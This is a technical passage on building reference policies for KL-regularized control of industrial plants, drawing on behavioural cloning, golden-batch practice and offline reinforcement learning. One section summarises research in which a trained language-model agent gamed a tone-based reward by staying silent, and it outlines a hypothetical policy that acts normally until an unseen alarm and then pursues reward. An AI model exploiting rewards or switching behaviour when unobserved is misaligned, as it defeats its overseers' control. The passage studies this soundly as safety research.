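The argument for pooling is that people's slips may cancel out. The main evidence comes from behavioural cloning, in which a program learns to imitate a person's recorded actions. Roger Chambers and Donald Michie tried this in 1969 with balancing a pole on a moving cart. They divided the possible situations into boxes and had the machine apply the action the person had favoured in each box.

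In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie quotes the argument that a machine trained by a person could outperform its trainer. A person reacts differently to the same situation on different occasions, and one mistake can drop the pole. The machine always makes the same choice in the same situation, so the person's errors are "averaged out". Later researchers called this the clean-up effect.

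If a person chooses the right one of two actions 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of 25 recorded choices is right 98% of the time. A controller that follows the majority would therefore make far fewer mistakes than the person who trained it.

Sammut reports the effect in flight simulation. Three people flew the same seven-stage flight plan 30 times each, producing about 90,000 recorded events. A program turned each pilot's records into decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, and then pruned the branches that seemed to reflect noise. The resulting autopilot flew very smoothly, apparently because pruning had removed the pilot's inconsistent actions and corrections after lapses of attention. In *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, Michie and Camacho (1994) likewise found that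 their autopilots controlled a simulated F-16 more tightly than the human pilot had.

Another clone learned from a human scheduler's decisions over 200 shifts how to assign workers to stations on a telephone assembly line. In tests on 25 simulated shifts with random disruptions, it did at least as well as the scheduler, according to Sammut, and achieved significantly better throughput than a program built with conventional optimization.

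It is less clear how dependable the effect is. Michie lists it in all four areas that a review covered: pole balancing, flight, cranes and scheduling. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, also finds it in every area studied, but only "occasionally". The two accounts are consistent if each area produced some clones that outperformed the humans they copied and others that did not. Michie gives no figure for the improvement, and he warns that standard methods do not reliably produce a successful clone from a given set of records.

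More importantly for the median operator, the best clones in all four areas came from one person's records. Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* (Slovenian for "Behavioural cloning with machine-learning methods"), note that people control the same system in different ways, and that all researchers in the field therefore advised against learning from several operators' records at once. Sammut's group separated its pilots for this reason. The clean-up effect is evidence for averaging one person's repeated attempts, but offers little support for averaging across people.

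Pooling may still work among operators who share a method and differ only in details. After Urbančič's six volunteers compared notes, one of them cut their best time from 75.6 to 56.8 seconds and their average from 137 to 120 seconds. This volunteer kept the same strategy and credited the gain to learning a single number. A median of such numbers could be useful among people with a common strategy, so a plant could group its crews by method, perhaps with Haavisto and Remes's clustering, and take a median only within each group.

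### Imitating the majority or keeping the odds

The clean-up effect may also fail to carry over to a reference policy because the early clones followed the majority and discarded the rest, whereas a reference for a KL penalty is normally a probability distribution. If operators make a slip 30% of the time, a faithful reference gives that slip a probability of 30%. Pooling more records makes this figure more accurate but does not reduce it.

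Training can then reduce the slip if the reward penalizes it. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.5, the slip's share falls from 30% to about 5%. If the reward doesn't penalize it, the share stays at 30%. Engineers could clean the reference beforehand by keeping only the most common action in each situation, but the regularized policy could then never use any other action. Giving the other actions a small probability would avoid this, but the policy would still be held closely to whatever the majority did.

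Cleaning can also remove useful variation. Michie describes a version of the pole-and-cart task in which the score depended mainly on how often the cart crossed the middle of the track. A program that imitated an expert balanced the pole more accurately than the expert did, but it scored poorly because the cart stayed near the middle without crossing it. The expert's small errors and corrections had carried the cart back and forth across the line. Similarly, an operator who nudges a feed rate up and down may be checking how the plant responds, and the median of many such nudges would look like no change in the feed rate.

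### Errors that operators share

Averaging across crews reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. Suppose five crews each misjudge the best temperature, with individual errors that have a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and all read a sensor that is off by 2 degrees. Averaging their judgments cuts the standard deviation of the individual errors to about 1.3 degrees but leaves the sensor's 2-degree error unchanged.

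Following the majority removes rare slips, but it can make a shared error worse. In the example with 25 recorded choices, if operators chose wrongly 70% of the time because they had been trained to, the majority would be wrong 98% of the time.

Operators at the same plant have many reasons to err in the same direction. In *The control room operator*, Li, McKee and colleagues (2011) studied two types of mineral processing plant in Australia through observation, interviews, surveys and documents. Operators typically controlled the process passively. They mistrusted or ignored alarms, and they distrusted, rejected or did not fully understand much of the technology. The researchers traced these habits mainly to displays that did not support the operators' work, along with insufficient training, poor handovers between shifts and badly allocated tasks. Replacing one operator with another would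 not change these workplace conditions.

The three meanings of the median operator can lead to different references when operators share a habit like this. Suppose every operator ignores a certain alarm 90% of the time. The middle-ranked operator and the pooled model both respond to it 10% of the time. Training from either reference can raise that rate, and a reward advantage of 2.2β makes responding as likely as ignoring. But if engineers record a response as 1 and no response as 0, the median is 0. A reference policy that uses this median never responds, and no reward can make the trained policy respond.

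Comparing operators with one another cannot expose an error they all make, but comparing settings with results sometimes can. Sammut describes a plant that turned uranium gas into fuel pellets. The process was so complex that no expert understood all of it, and operators had largely worked by feel. When a program learned to predict yield from the plant's records, only three of the seven measured quantities turned out to matter. Controlling those three raised the yield significantly.

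### Caution and rare emergencies

Some of the behavior operators share is caution that a faster controller may not need. If a vessel has a limit of 100 degrees, a crew that checks it every few minutes may sensibly run it at 92, while a controller that reacts every ten seconds might be able to run it at 97. With the narrow reference and the reward from the first valve example, the regularized policy would settle at about 94.2, keeping more than half of the extra 5 degrees of margin that the crew needed because they reacted more slowly.

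Some of the margin may be justified, though. The crew may have learned that running hotter cracks the lining after a year, which an hourly reward would not reflect. Operators' records show how much room they left below the limit, but seldom why, and a median combines sensible margins with outdated ones.

Emergencies are a harder problem because the records contain so few of them. If a plant has two serious upsets in a year and five crews are equally likely to be on duty, the chance that a particular crew sees neither is 64%. The records of the crew ranked in the middle therefore probably don't show how to handle one. A pooled model includes every upset, but they make up only a few hours among thousands of ordinary ones.

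Clones trained on a narrow range of experience can be fragile. Urbančič and Bratko found that in flight and crane control, even a slightly different starting state could cause a clone serious difficulty. Sammut explains that a person flying straight and level in still air has little to correct, so the record contains few examples of recovering from a disturbance. Adding random turbulence while people generated the examples produced more robust autopilots. A plant can introduce disturbances in a training simulator, though few managers would allow them to be introduced deliberately in the real process.

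Taking the median discards rare expertise even where records of it exist. Suppose one crew of five has learned to cut the feed at once when much harder ore arrives, and the other four wait, so the median crew waits. A model trained on all five crews' records cuts the feed 20% of the time, so this better response needs a reward advantage of 1.4β to become as likely as waiting. *Unlocking processing potential by empowering our operators* argues that expert operators become crucial when the feed material changes greatly, because automated expert systems usually handle only small changes well. A reference that represents the typical operator is least helpful during these large changes, but selecting records by results has its own problems.

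### Would the crew recognize it?

Familiarity seems to be the strongest argument for a human reference, since the people supervising the controller would be watching something like their own work. How familiar it is depends on which median operator the engineers have chosen. Ben's colleagues have probably seen how he runs the dryer and know what to expect, but nobody has seen it run on the median of each setting. A pooled model takes actions that individual operators would recognize, but may combine or alternate them in ways that none of them would recognize.

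Bratko shows that even a clone of one person can behave unlike that person. Eight students tried to learn the pole-and-cart task from four bars on a screen. Two who had succeeded at least once then spent about a week trying to program their skill, but none of their programs completed the task. Later, one of them recorded two careful ten-second demonstrations, from which a learning program produced several working controllers.

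One of these cloned controllers performed well but moved differently from the student. The student usually kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps, whereas the clone reversed its push about five times as often. Its motion looked more like a textbook controller's. Bratko then gave a learning program the direction of the previous push and a simple description of the situation, such as whether the pole was leaning left or right. The rules it learned captured the student's strategy more clearly. If an imitation moved a plant's valve five times as often as the operators do, it would look wrong to them and wear out the valve sooner.

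People can also find it hard to work with a method that is not their own. One of Urbančič's volunteers, who had not yet developed a consistent strategy, became confused when she tried to combine her approach with someone else's instructions, and she did not improve. In a second experiment, with a physical model of a crane, two volunteers improved their times by 13.5% and 20% after a discussion. Another could not improve and felt too used to an established way of working. These volunteers controlled the crane themselves, which is a different job from supervising a machine that controls it. The cloning experiments evaluated controllers on their performance and the readability of their rules, so they don't show whether a crew would find a controller easier to supervise because its reference came from human operators.

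## The best shift as the reference

Taking the median of all operators discards rare expertise, so engineers may prefer to copy the plant's best results. They search the records for the best shift, the period of operation with the highest yield, output or profit, and build the reference from it. In batch plants, which make product in separate runs, a similar reference is called the golden batch. Rockwell Automation's *golden batch identifies optimum process quality* quotes a definition of it as the time profile of measurements from one batch that met its quality targets. According to Yokogawa's *Match the "Golden" Batch*, many companies have traditionally used a single batch as their standard.

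The best shift's settings work together, as the middle-ranked operator's do, and the staff know that the result is achievable. But it is hard to work out why the shift went well.

### Settings, responses and weights

Copying the best shift can mean copying its settings. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes two layers of control that many batch plants have. A recipe sets the targets for each phase of the batch, and PID controllers track them. Engineers who copy a golden batch's settings reuse its targets. If the golden batch held the reactor at 82 degrees for three hours, every later batch will too, even if the raw material is different.

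Engineers can instead copy the crew's responses by fitting a policy to predict what the crew did in each situation, such as cutting the feed when the temperature climbed. Responses carry over to new conditions better than fixed settings do. But the best shift is an even worse source of them than the middle-ranked crew's records, because good results tend to come from shifts in which nothing went wrong. Suppose an upset occurs in one shift in ten and lowers the result by 5 points, and results otherwise vary with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The best of 100 shifts will almost certainly be one without an upset.

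A reference based on a single shift can also be too narrow. In the earlier example, if the crew kept the valve near 60 with a standard deviation of only 1, the regularized policy would settle at 61.7, even though the best position is 70.

A third option is to keep all the records but give better runs more weight when fitting the reference. The reference then still gives some probability to responses that appear only in mediocre shifts.

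### How much of a record result is luck

Suppose a shift's result is the sum of skill, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and luck, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Both follow a bell curve and are independent from shift to shift. The results then have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24 points.

The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 shifts looks about 5.6 points better than average. Skill accounts for only a fifth of the variance, so we expect only about 1.1 of those points to come from skill. The other 4.5 come from luck, which a controller will not reproduce even if it copies the crew's actions perfectly.

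Averaging several shifts by the same crew reduces the luck. If a crew's skill is constant, the variance of the luck in its average over n shifts is 4/n, and

expected skill = average result / (1 + 4/n),

with both measured from the plant's mean. A crew that is 2 points above average on one shift has an expected skill advantage of 0.4 points. If it is 2 points above average over 25 shifts, the expected advantage is 1.7.

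The table applies the formula to the crew with the best average.

| Records | Best crew's apparent advantage | Expected advantage in skill |
|---|---|---|
| 100 crews, 1 shift each | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 20 crews, 5 shifts each | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 crews, 20 shifts each | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 crews, 25 shifts each | 2.7 | 2.3 |

A real plant is most like the third row. With only five crews, the best one is unlikely to be exceptional, so its expected skill is about the same as in the first row. But more than 80% of its apparent advantage is now real, and engineers have 20 shifts to learn from. Picking the single best shift from the same five crews would give lower expected skill, because it ignores most of the evidence about each crew.

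Using several good shifts also keeps most of the best shift's skill advantage. When all 100 shifts are independent, the ten best have an expected skill advantage of about 0.8 points, compared with 1.1 for the single best, and they supply ten times as much data.

### Feed, weather and equipment

Averaging only removes luck that changes from shift to shift. A crew that always works nights may have colder cooling water, and a delivery of good ore may last a week. If half of the variance in luck persists across a crew's shifts, skill can account for at most a third of the variance in crew averages, however many shifts they include.

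Lasting differences like these also confound comparisons between settings. A crew may raise a mill's feed rate because the ore is soft, in which case the soft ore causes both the high feed rate and the good result. A controller that copies that feed rate will overload the mill when hard ore arrives. Comparing only shifts with similar ore would help, if the plant recorded the ore's hardness.

Adjusting for the feed can matter a great deal. *Maximizing Batch Yield in the Presence of Upstream Disturbances with Multivariate Modeling* (2021), a presentation to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, notes that a plant's supposedly optimized profile is often just the past batch with the best result. Its case study of a batch reactor used a statistical model to predict yield from feed quality and reactor conditions. An optimizer then used the model to adjust the profile for a disturbance in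 the feed, within historical operating limits. The predicted yield was 40% higher than with the standard profile, but the prediction came from the same model the optimizer used, so the real gain could be smaller.

Equipment condition is harder to adjust for because it may change without anyone knowing. Chemical Processing's *Online Analytics Improves Batch Operations* (2011) describes a six-month trial of monitoring software at a Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen, France. The software detected the start of a blockage, a cooling fault that made a reactor run slightly hot, and a boiler that was disturbing the heating system. It also detected a faulty flow meter that the plant's usual monitoring had missed.

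Repairing such a meter makes the old figures misleading, as with the faulty temperature sensor earlier. If the meter read 95 kilograms whenever 100 went in, engineers who repair it and then follow the golden batch's log will add 5% too little.

### Costs that appear later

A crew can also get a good result by passing costs on to later shifts. It might postpone cleaning a filter or run a furnace hot enough to shorten the life of its lining. If running hot gains 3 points today and adds 5 points of repairs in six months, the crew's shift looks better even though the plant loses 2 points overall. Choosing the best shift favours such methods because the repairs count against a later shift.

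Thin safety margins create a similar problem. Durkin and colleagues note that operators sometimes push a polymer reactor's targets too high or too low to speed up a change of product, which risks breaking safety limits. Suppose a shortcut gains 1.5 points per shift but has a 1% chance of causing a shutdown that loses 200 points. On average, it loses half a point per shift. But if crews used it on 20 of the recorded shifts, there is an 82% chance that the records contain no shutdown and make the shortcut look like good practice.

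*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) partly addresses this problem by choosing the highest-return runs from among the safe ones and treating every unsafe run as an example to avoid, regardless of its return. This removes runs that broke a limit, but a run that came within half a degree of the limit still counts as safe. Engineers could instead require a minimum margin, though they would need to know how large it should be.

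### From golden batch to golden profile

Process engineers have criticized the golden batch for other reasons too. The Chemical Processing article, written by employees of Lubrizol and its software partner Emerson, argues that a single batch doesn't show which variations are acceptable or how the variables interact, and that plants trying to replicate it are often chasing "fool's gold". It recommends a "golden profile", a statistical model built from many acceptable batches.

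Nomikos and MacGregor's *Monitoring Batch Processes Using Multiway Principal Component Analysis* describes a monitoring method that needs only a database of past successful batches. The method compresses the many measurements from each batch into a few underlying variables, which engineers can plot on simple charts to track a new batch.

Engineers at Rockwell Automation describe a simpler version in *The golden batch-driven root cause analysis for anomalies in bioreactor fermentation process* (2024). Their profile is the average of each measurement at each moment across healthy batches, with limits three standard deviations on either side. They tested it on 100 simulated penicillin batches, 67 of which reached the target concentration.

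Limits on each variable separately can miss a bad combination. In the dryer example, where each operator raises a different setting by 10, each setting averages 53.3 and its limits run from about 39 to 67. A batch dried with all three settings at 50 is well within every limit but still comes out wet. A model of how the settings vary together can detect the bad combination.

Yokogawa mentions that some companies assemble a different kind of composite from the best example of each stage. Suppose a batch has four independent stages that contribute equally to the skill and luck in the earlier calculation. Choosing the best of 100 examples for each stage gives a composite that looks 11.2 points better than average, with an expected skill advantage of 2.2 points. This skill advantage is twice that of the best whole batch, but only if the stages fit together. A fast heating stage may leave material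 that the chosen cooling stage can't handle.

Engineers developed golden profiles mainly to detect faults, and a profile that detects faults well may be a weak reference for a controller. A golden profile depends less on one batch's luck than a golden batch does, and it shows more of the acceptable range. But if two-thirds of batches are acceptable, their average skill advantage in the same calculation is only about 0.2 points, so the profile reflects barely more skill than an average batch.

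### Selecting records by their results

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have studied the same selection problem. One popular approach is to train a model to predict which action an operator took, given the situation and the total reward, or return, that followed. The user then asks for the actions that go with a high return. A simpler approach is to imitate only the runs with the highest returns.

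*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how both can fail when outcomes depend on chance. In its example, a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The recorded player chooses the safe action, this gamble and a second gamble equally often. Among the records with a return of exactly 1, two-thirds come from the safe action and one-third from the first gamble. A policy that imitates these records averages −0.17, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

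They also tested a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The model conditioned on high returns won 57% of games, and using all five million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve it. A method that estimates the long-run value of each action won 70%.

The paper's own method, ESPER, won 81%. It groups runs by the player's behaviour, ignoring how random events turned out, and gives each run its group's average return. This resembles judging a crew by its average over many shifts. ESPER needs a good model of how the system responds to actions, which may be hard to learn for a complex plant.

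Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the requested return:

shortfall ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

Here ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α is the share of records that reach the requested return, H is the number of steps, and each step earns between 0 and 1. With ten steps, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a surprise and a return that 1% of records reach, the bound is 10.2. The highest possible return is 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. Because α is in the denominator, asking for a rarer return weakens the guarantee.

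One of their examples translates easily to a plant. Suppose crews use a good method on 10 shifts out of 100, and it succeeds 90% of the time. On the other 90 shifts they use a bad method, which succeeds 10% of the time. Each method produces nine successes, so a policy that imitates the successful shifts uses each method half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, although the records are enough to identify the method that succeeds 90% of the time.

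Imitating successes still improves on the original crews, who succeeded only 18% of the time. Russo proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) that exactly imitating successful runs never lowers the success rate. For a single decision, the relative gain equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean of the actions' success rates. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the mean is 0.18, so the gain is (0.24/0.18)², or 178%, which raises the success rate from 18% to 50%. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitation closes only 1% of the gap to always choosing the better one.

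The guarantee requires "success" to match the plant's actual objective. Defining success as a return above a high threshold can break this condition. Russo gives an example in which a policy tries 100 options equally often. One reliably returns close to 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but many of their returns are near 0 or 1.

The table gives the share of the good option among the selected records, using a typical volatile option for all 99.

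| How records count | Share of the good option |
|---|---|
| All equally | 1% |
| In proportion to return | 1.8% |
| Only returns above 0.9 | 2.8% |
| Only returns above 0.99 | 0.2% |

A fairly high threshold helps because the good option exceeds it more often than the others do. At a threshold of 0.99, the volatile options exceed it more often than the good one does, and the selected records are worse than the originals. A plant that copies only its best shift uses the highest threshold its records allow. Weighting records in proportion to their return is safer because it keeps Russo's guarantee, though the gain is smaller.

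Selecting whole runs also prevents engineers from combining the good start of one shift with the good finish of another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that methods estimating the value of individual actions can combine runs this way, and these methods performed best on most of their benchmarks. But on a robot-hand task with only 25 human demonstrations, conditioning the policy on high returns worked better than one of these methods, which was unstable with so little data.

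### Giving better runs more weight

The argument for favouring good runs is that ordinary offline reinforcement learning can imitate bad ones too closely. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, argue that most of these methods are "anchored" to the average behaviour in the records, even when most runs are poor. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* shows this effect in a simulated polymer reactor, where a policy that simply imitated all the recorded runs corrected the polymer concentration slowly, probably because slow responses dominated the records.

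Hong and colleagues keep every run but sample each one during training with a weight proportional to exp(return/α). These weights have the same exponential form as the regularized policy, with α in place of β, so a very small α puts almost all the weight on the best run.

A second version subtracts from each return the average return expected from the same starting conditions. In a plant, this would compare a batch made from good feed with other batches made from good feed, as long as the starting measurements describe the feed. It can't correct for a boiler that fails halfway through.

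They tested the weights on simulated walking and running robots. A competent policy produced 1% to 50% of the data, and a random policy produced the rest. With only 5% to 10% good runs, the weighted methods did as well as the same algorithms trained entirely on expert data. Keeping just the top 10% of runs helped a little in most cases, but not when only 1% of the runs were good.

These results are consistent with Paster and colleagues' work. The simulated robots behave almost deterministically, and an expert run differs greatly from a random one, so nearly all the variation in their returns comes from skill. In the shift calculation, most of the variation comes from luck. Hong and colleagues prove that their guarantee needs predictable dynamics, although the weights also helped on some simple control tasks with added randomness.

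Their method also needs complete runs that start from comparable conditions. Batches usually meet this requirement, but a shift at a continuous plant starts with the plant in whatever state the previous crew left it.

Newer tests mostly support favouring good runs when poor ones are common. *Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Learning-Based Trajectory Valuation* (2025) reports that simulated robots train faster and perform better when training prioritises high-quality runs. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) finds that offline reinforcement learning tends to beat plain imitation when poor data are abundant, and attributes this to methods that give low-quality actions less weight.

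There are exceptions outside these simulations. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes that offline reinforcement learning can do much worse than imitation on camera-guided robot tasks, even when it has both successful and failed attempts to learn from. Learning from failures requires an accurate estimate of how good each action was, and a poor estimate can do more harm than leaving the failures out.

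### HOFLON: trying to beat the best recorded run

HOFLON, which Durkin and colleagues designed without a reference policy, aims to do better than any single run in the records by recombining parts of many. At each step, the controller chooses the action a that maximizes

predicted return − λ₁ · (distance from past data) − λ₂ · (change from the last action)².

A model trained on past runs predicts the return. An autoencoder measures the distance from past data. This network compresses each combination of plant state and action into four numbers, then reconstructs the combination from them. It reconstructs familiar combinations well, so a large error suggests that the combination is unlike anything in the records. The last term prevents abrupt moves that would wear out the equipment.

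Durkin and colleagues tested HOFLON on two simulated plants. The "historical" data for each plant came from 100 simulated runs under a PI controller with randomly varied tuning, so the comparison involves no human operators.

The first test was the start-up of a polymerization reactor. The controller had to raise the polymer concentration from zero to 100 kilograms per cubic metre while holding the temperature near 350 kelvin, because the reaction releases heat and can run away. It adjusted the initiator feed and the coolant temperature every half hour for 100 hours. The table gives the average total reward over 100 runs. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is a standard offline method that imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones.

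| Controller | Average total reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Historical PI runs | 10,135 | 1,561 |
| IQL | 10,583 | 86 |
| HOFLON | 13,044 | 139 |

HOFLON's average was 29% above the historical average, and it also tracked both temperature and concentration more closely than the other two.

The paper says that HOFLON's average also exceeded the best historical run in both plants, but it doesn't report that run's reward. For the reactor, HOFLON's average is 1.9 historical standard deviations above the historical mean. If the historical rewards followed a bell curve, about three of the 100 runs would have scored higher. The claim can still be true if the best runs clustered below HOFLON's average, which is plausible because reward cannot rise above what a run earns by staying exactly on target. HOFLON's margin over the best run must be much smaller than its 29% margin over the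 historical average.

In the second test, a paper machine had to switch to a heavier grade. The target weight rose from 64 to 102 grams per square metre and the target ash content from 7% to 17%, while the moisture target stayed at 9%. HOFLON controlled four inputs, including the machine's speed and steam pressure. It tracked ash and moisture better than the historical controller and IQL, but tracked weight slightly worse. Its reported total reward was also much higher, but the results table lists the same historical and IQL rewards for the paper machine as for the reactor, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

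These simulations avoid most of the problems that make a real best shift misleading. Differences in tuning, which are a form of skill, probably explain most of the variation between runs, and neither simulation includes changing feed quality or ageing equipment. HOFLON would also give little weight to losses that appear later, because its return model multiplies the value of future rewards by 0.9 for each step. In the reactor, a loss that appears a day later counts for only 0.6% of its size.

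## When the reference has to be estimated from records

Engineers can calculate a language model's probabilities, but they have to estimate an operator's from plant records. When the reference is a median operator or a best shift, training therefore usually uses a statistical model of that operator or shift.

Write ref for the operators' true policy, est for the model fitted to their records, and π for the new policy. The penalty the controller trains against is then

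KL(π ‖ est) = KL(π ‖ ref) + Σ π(a) · log( ref(a) / est(a) ).

The last sum is the error, averaged over the actions that the new policy takes. Fitting a model to the log reduces a different average, over the actions that the operators took. The model can therefore fit the log almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the actions that training favours. Suppose operators take some action one time in a million, and the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. This worsens the model's average fit by only about 0.001 nats, but it lowers the estimated divergence of a policy that always takes that action from 13.8 nats to 6.9.

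### Missing signals and small samples

Operators often react to things that no sensor records. Suppose a mill is overloaded 20% of the time and sounds dull when it is, and the crew cuts the feed whenever they hear that sound. If the log doesn't record sound and the other readings look normal, it will show the crew cutting the feed in 20% of seemingly identical situations.

The fitted model treats this as random variation. A controller that copies the model cuts the feed 20% of the time whatever the mill is doing, so it misses 80% of the overloads and makes needless cuts at other times. More records of the same kind would only make the 20% figure more precise.

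The penalty also becomes too weak. The real crew always cuts the feed during an overload, so if the reference included the sound, a policy that failed to do so would receive an infinite penalty. Under the fitted model, a policy that never cuts the feed has a divergence of only 0.22 nats, so a small reward for throughput would be enough to remove the crew's protection against overloads.

Too few examples can have the opposite effect. If operators take an action 1% of the time and the log contains 50 examples of the situation, the action has a 61% chance of never appearing. An estimate based on counts then gives it zero probability, and no reward can make the regularized policy take it.

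For a continuous setting such as a valve position, a small sample tends to make the operators look too consistent. If engineers fit a bell curve to five readings by maximum likelihood, the standard method, the penalty for moving a given distance from its centre is on average 2.5 times as strong as it should be. With 30 readings, it is 1.1 times as strong. A plant with hundreds of sensors seldom repeats exactly the same state, so the estimate has to draw on readings from similar states, and it depends on how the model measures similarity.

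### False confidence in unvisited states

A model fitted to records also makes predictions for states that the records don't contain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* examines a common choice of model, a neural network that outputs the centre and width of a bell curve over actions for each state. The width often shrank towards zero away from the demonstrations, where it should have grown to reflect greater uncertainty.

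With such a network as the reference, the penalty is strongest in the states that the records cover least. Suppose the fitted standard deviation for a valve's position is 2 points in familiar states and 0.1 in an unfamiliar one. Moving the average position by 5 points, with the standard deviation unchanged, gives a divergence of 3.1 nats in the familiar states and 1,250 in the unfamiliar one. In the unfamiliar state, the penalty then pulls the controller towards a position that no operator chose.

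The researchers isolated the effect of the reference's variance by changing it while keeping the average actions fixed. Smaller variances produced larger penalties and unstable training, and sometimes prevented learning altogether. Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem, because the reference still pulled the policy towards a poor guess. Averaging several networks did not reliably solve it either.

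The paper's remedy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door, the researchers gave every reference the same average actions, which alone succeeded about 80% of the time. Training with the neural networks' uncertainty estimates reached at most 20% success and later got worse, while training with the Gaussian process's estimates reached nearly 100%.

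A Gaussian process is harder to use with a large plant log. In one test with 15,000 records, each round of training took 47 seconds, compared with 12 for a single network. The time to evaluate the reference grows with the square of the number of records, so a year of readings taken every minute would need about 1,200 times as much computation for that step as 15,000 records, unless engineers thinned the data or used an approximation.

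The robots could also practise in simulation, where a wide reference helped by leaving them free to explore. A controller trained only on logs can't test its actions. If the reference is wide in situations the logs don't cover, to reflect the lack of data, the penalty hardly restrains the controller there.

### A reference that cannot rule things out

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this weakness in references that predict how a trusted person would behave. It analyses an ideal predictor that assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about the person, starting with more weight on simpler ones, and updates the weights as evidence arrives.

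In a plant, one hypothesis might be that the crew will go on behaving as it has, and another that it will do so only until a new alarm sounds, and then do whatever maximizes the reward. If the alarm has never sounded, both hypotheses fit the records equally well. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, it starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first, and the records do not change that ratio.

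A policy that adopts the reward-maximizing behaviour after the alarm therefore has a divergence of at most about 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million. This bound doesn't increase, however long the policy runs afterwards. Collecting more ordinary records doesn't help, because they contain no evidence about the alarm. Simple unprecedented events do become rarer with more experience, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

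The ideal predictor is impossible to compute, so the team looked for similar behaviour in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. The open model Mixtral 8x7B played the student and was also the reference. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from the reference to 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation, instead of setting a penalty strength.

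With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the reward model scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the conversation contained several silences, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added little divergence. Agents limited to 10 nats also shifted toward silence but did not stay silent throughout.

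GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team used as a judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to that of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons and to that of the 10-nat agents in 85%. A limit of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that a teacher would be so silent in even that small a share of real conversations, so the agents had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

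The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that training can find and exploit a simple pattern that the reference hasn't ruled out, but it doesn't show that the policies with the highest reward are generally simple. It also shows why total divergence matters as well as the average per token. When the researchers lengthened the conversations and kept the 20-nat limit, the average fell but silence became more frequent.

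Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, based on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.9 to an operator opening a valve and 0.1 to leaving it alone, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The reference gives opening the valve 0.6 and leaving it alone 0.1, and the controller asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

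If the set includes a correct model of the person, this reference never gives an action more probability than the person does, so the penalty is at least as strong as it would be with the person's true policy. The controller may often need help in unfamiliar situations, but requests provably become rarer over time, and a control room has someone to ask. However, nobody has found a practical way to compute this reference, and a handful of trained networks might all miss the same possibility.

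### Logs from bad, mediocre and optimized controllers

*Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2020) tests how the quality and variety of the records affect learning on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated control problem with features of gas and wind turbines. The researchers generated logs of 100,000 steps from three controllers. A good one was optimized for the task, a mediocre one steered the plant towards a fixed operating point, as an operator might instruct an automatic controller to do, and a bad one steered it towards a deliberately poor point. The researchers also replaced some actions with random ones.

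They used these logs to compare several learning methods, including BRAC and their own, MOOSE. BRAC, from Wu, Tucker and Nachum's 2019 framework, fits a model of the policy that produced the log and penalizes divergence from that model. MOOSE learns a simulator of the plant from the log and, like HOFLON, uses an autoencoder to penalize combinations of state and action unlike those in the records. It does not estimate the policy that produced the log.

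The table gives the 10th percentile of the returns from policies produced late in training. Values closer to zero are better. The researchers chose this measure because engineers who have only a log cannot reliably identify the best training run.

| Controller that produced the log | Random actions | BRAC | MOOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0% | −266 | −322 |
| Bad | 20% | −248 | −126 |
| Bad | 60% | −190 | −90 |
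| Mediocre | 0% | −114 | −83 |
| Mediocre | 20% | −103 | −77 |
| Mediocre | 60% | −99 | −71 |
| Optimized | 0% | −113 | −60 |
| Optimized | 20% | −77 | −60 |
| Optimized | 60% | −89 | −62 |

For MOOSE, random actions were most valuable when the controller was bad, because its log otherwise contained almost nothing better to learn from. Making 20% of the actions random gave about 85% of the improvement that making 60% random did. The optimized controller's log already contained good actions, so adding random ones made the result slightly worse.

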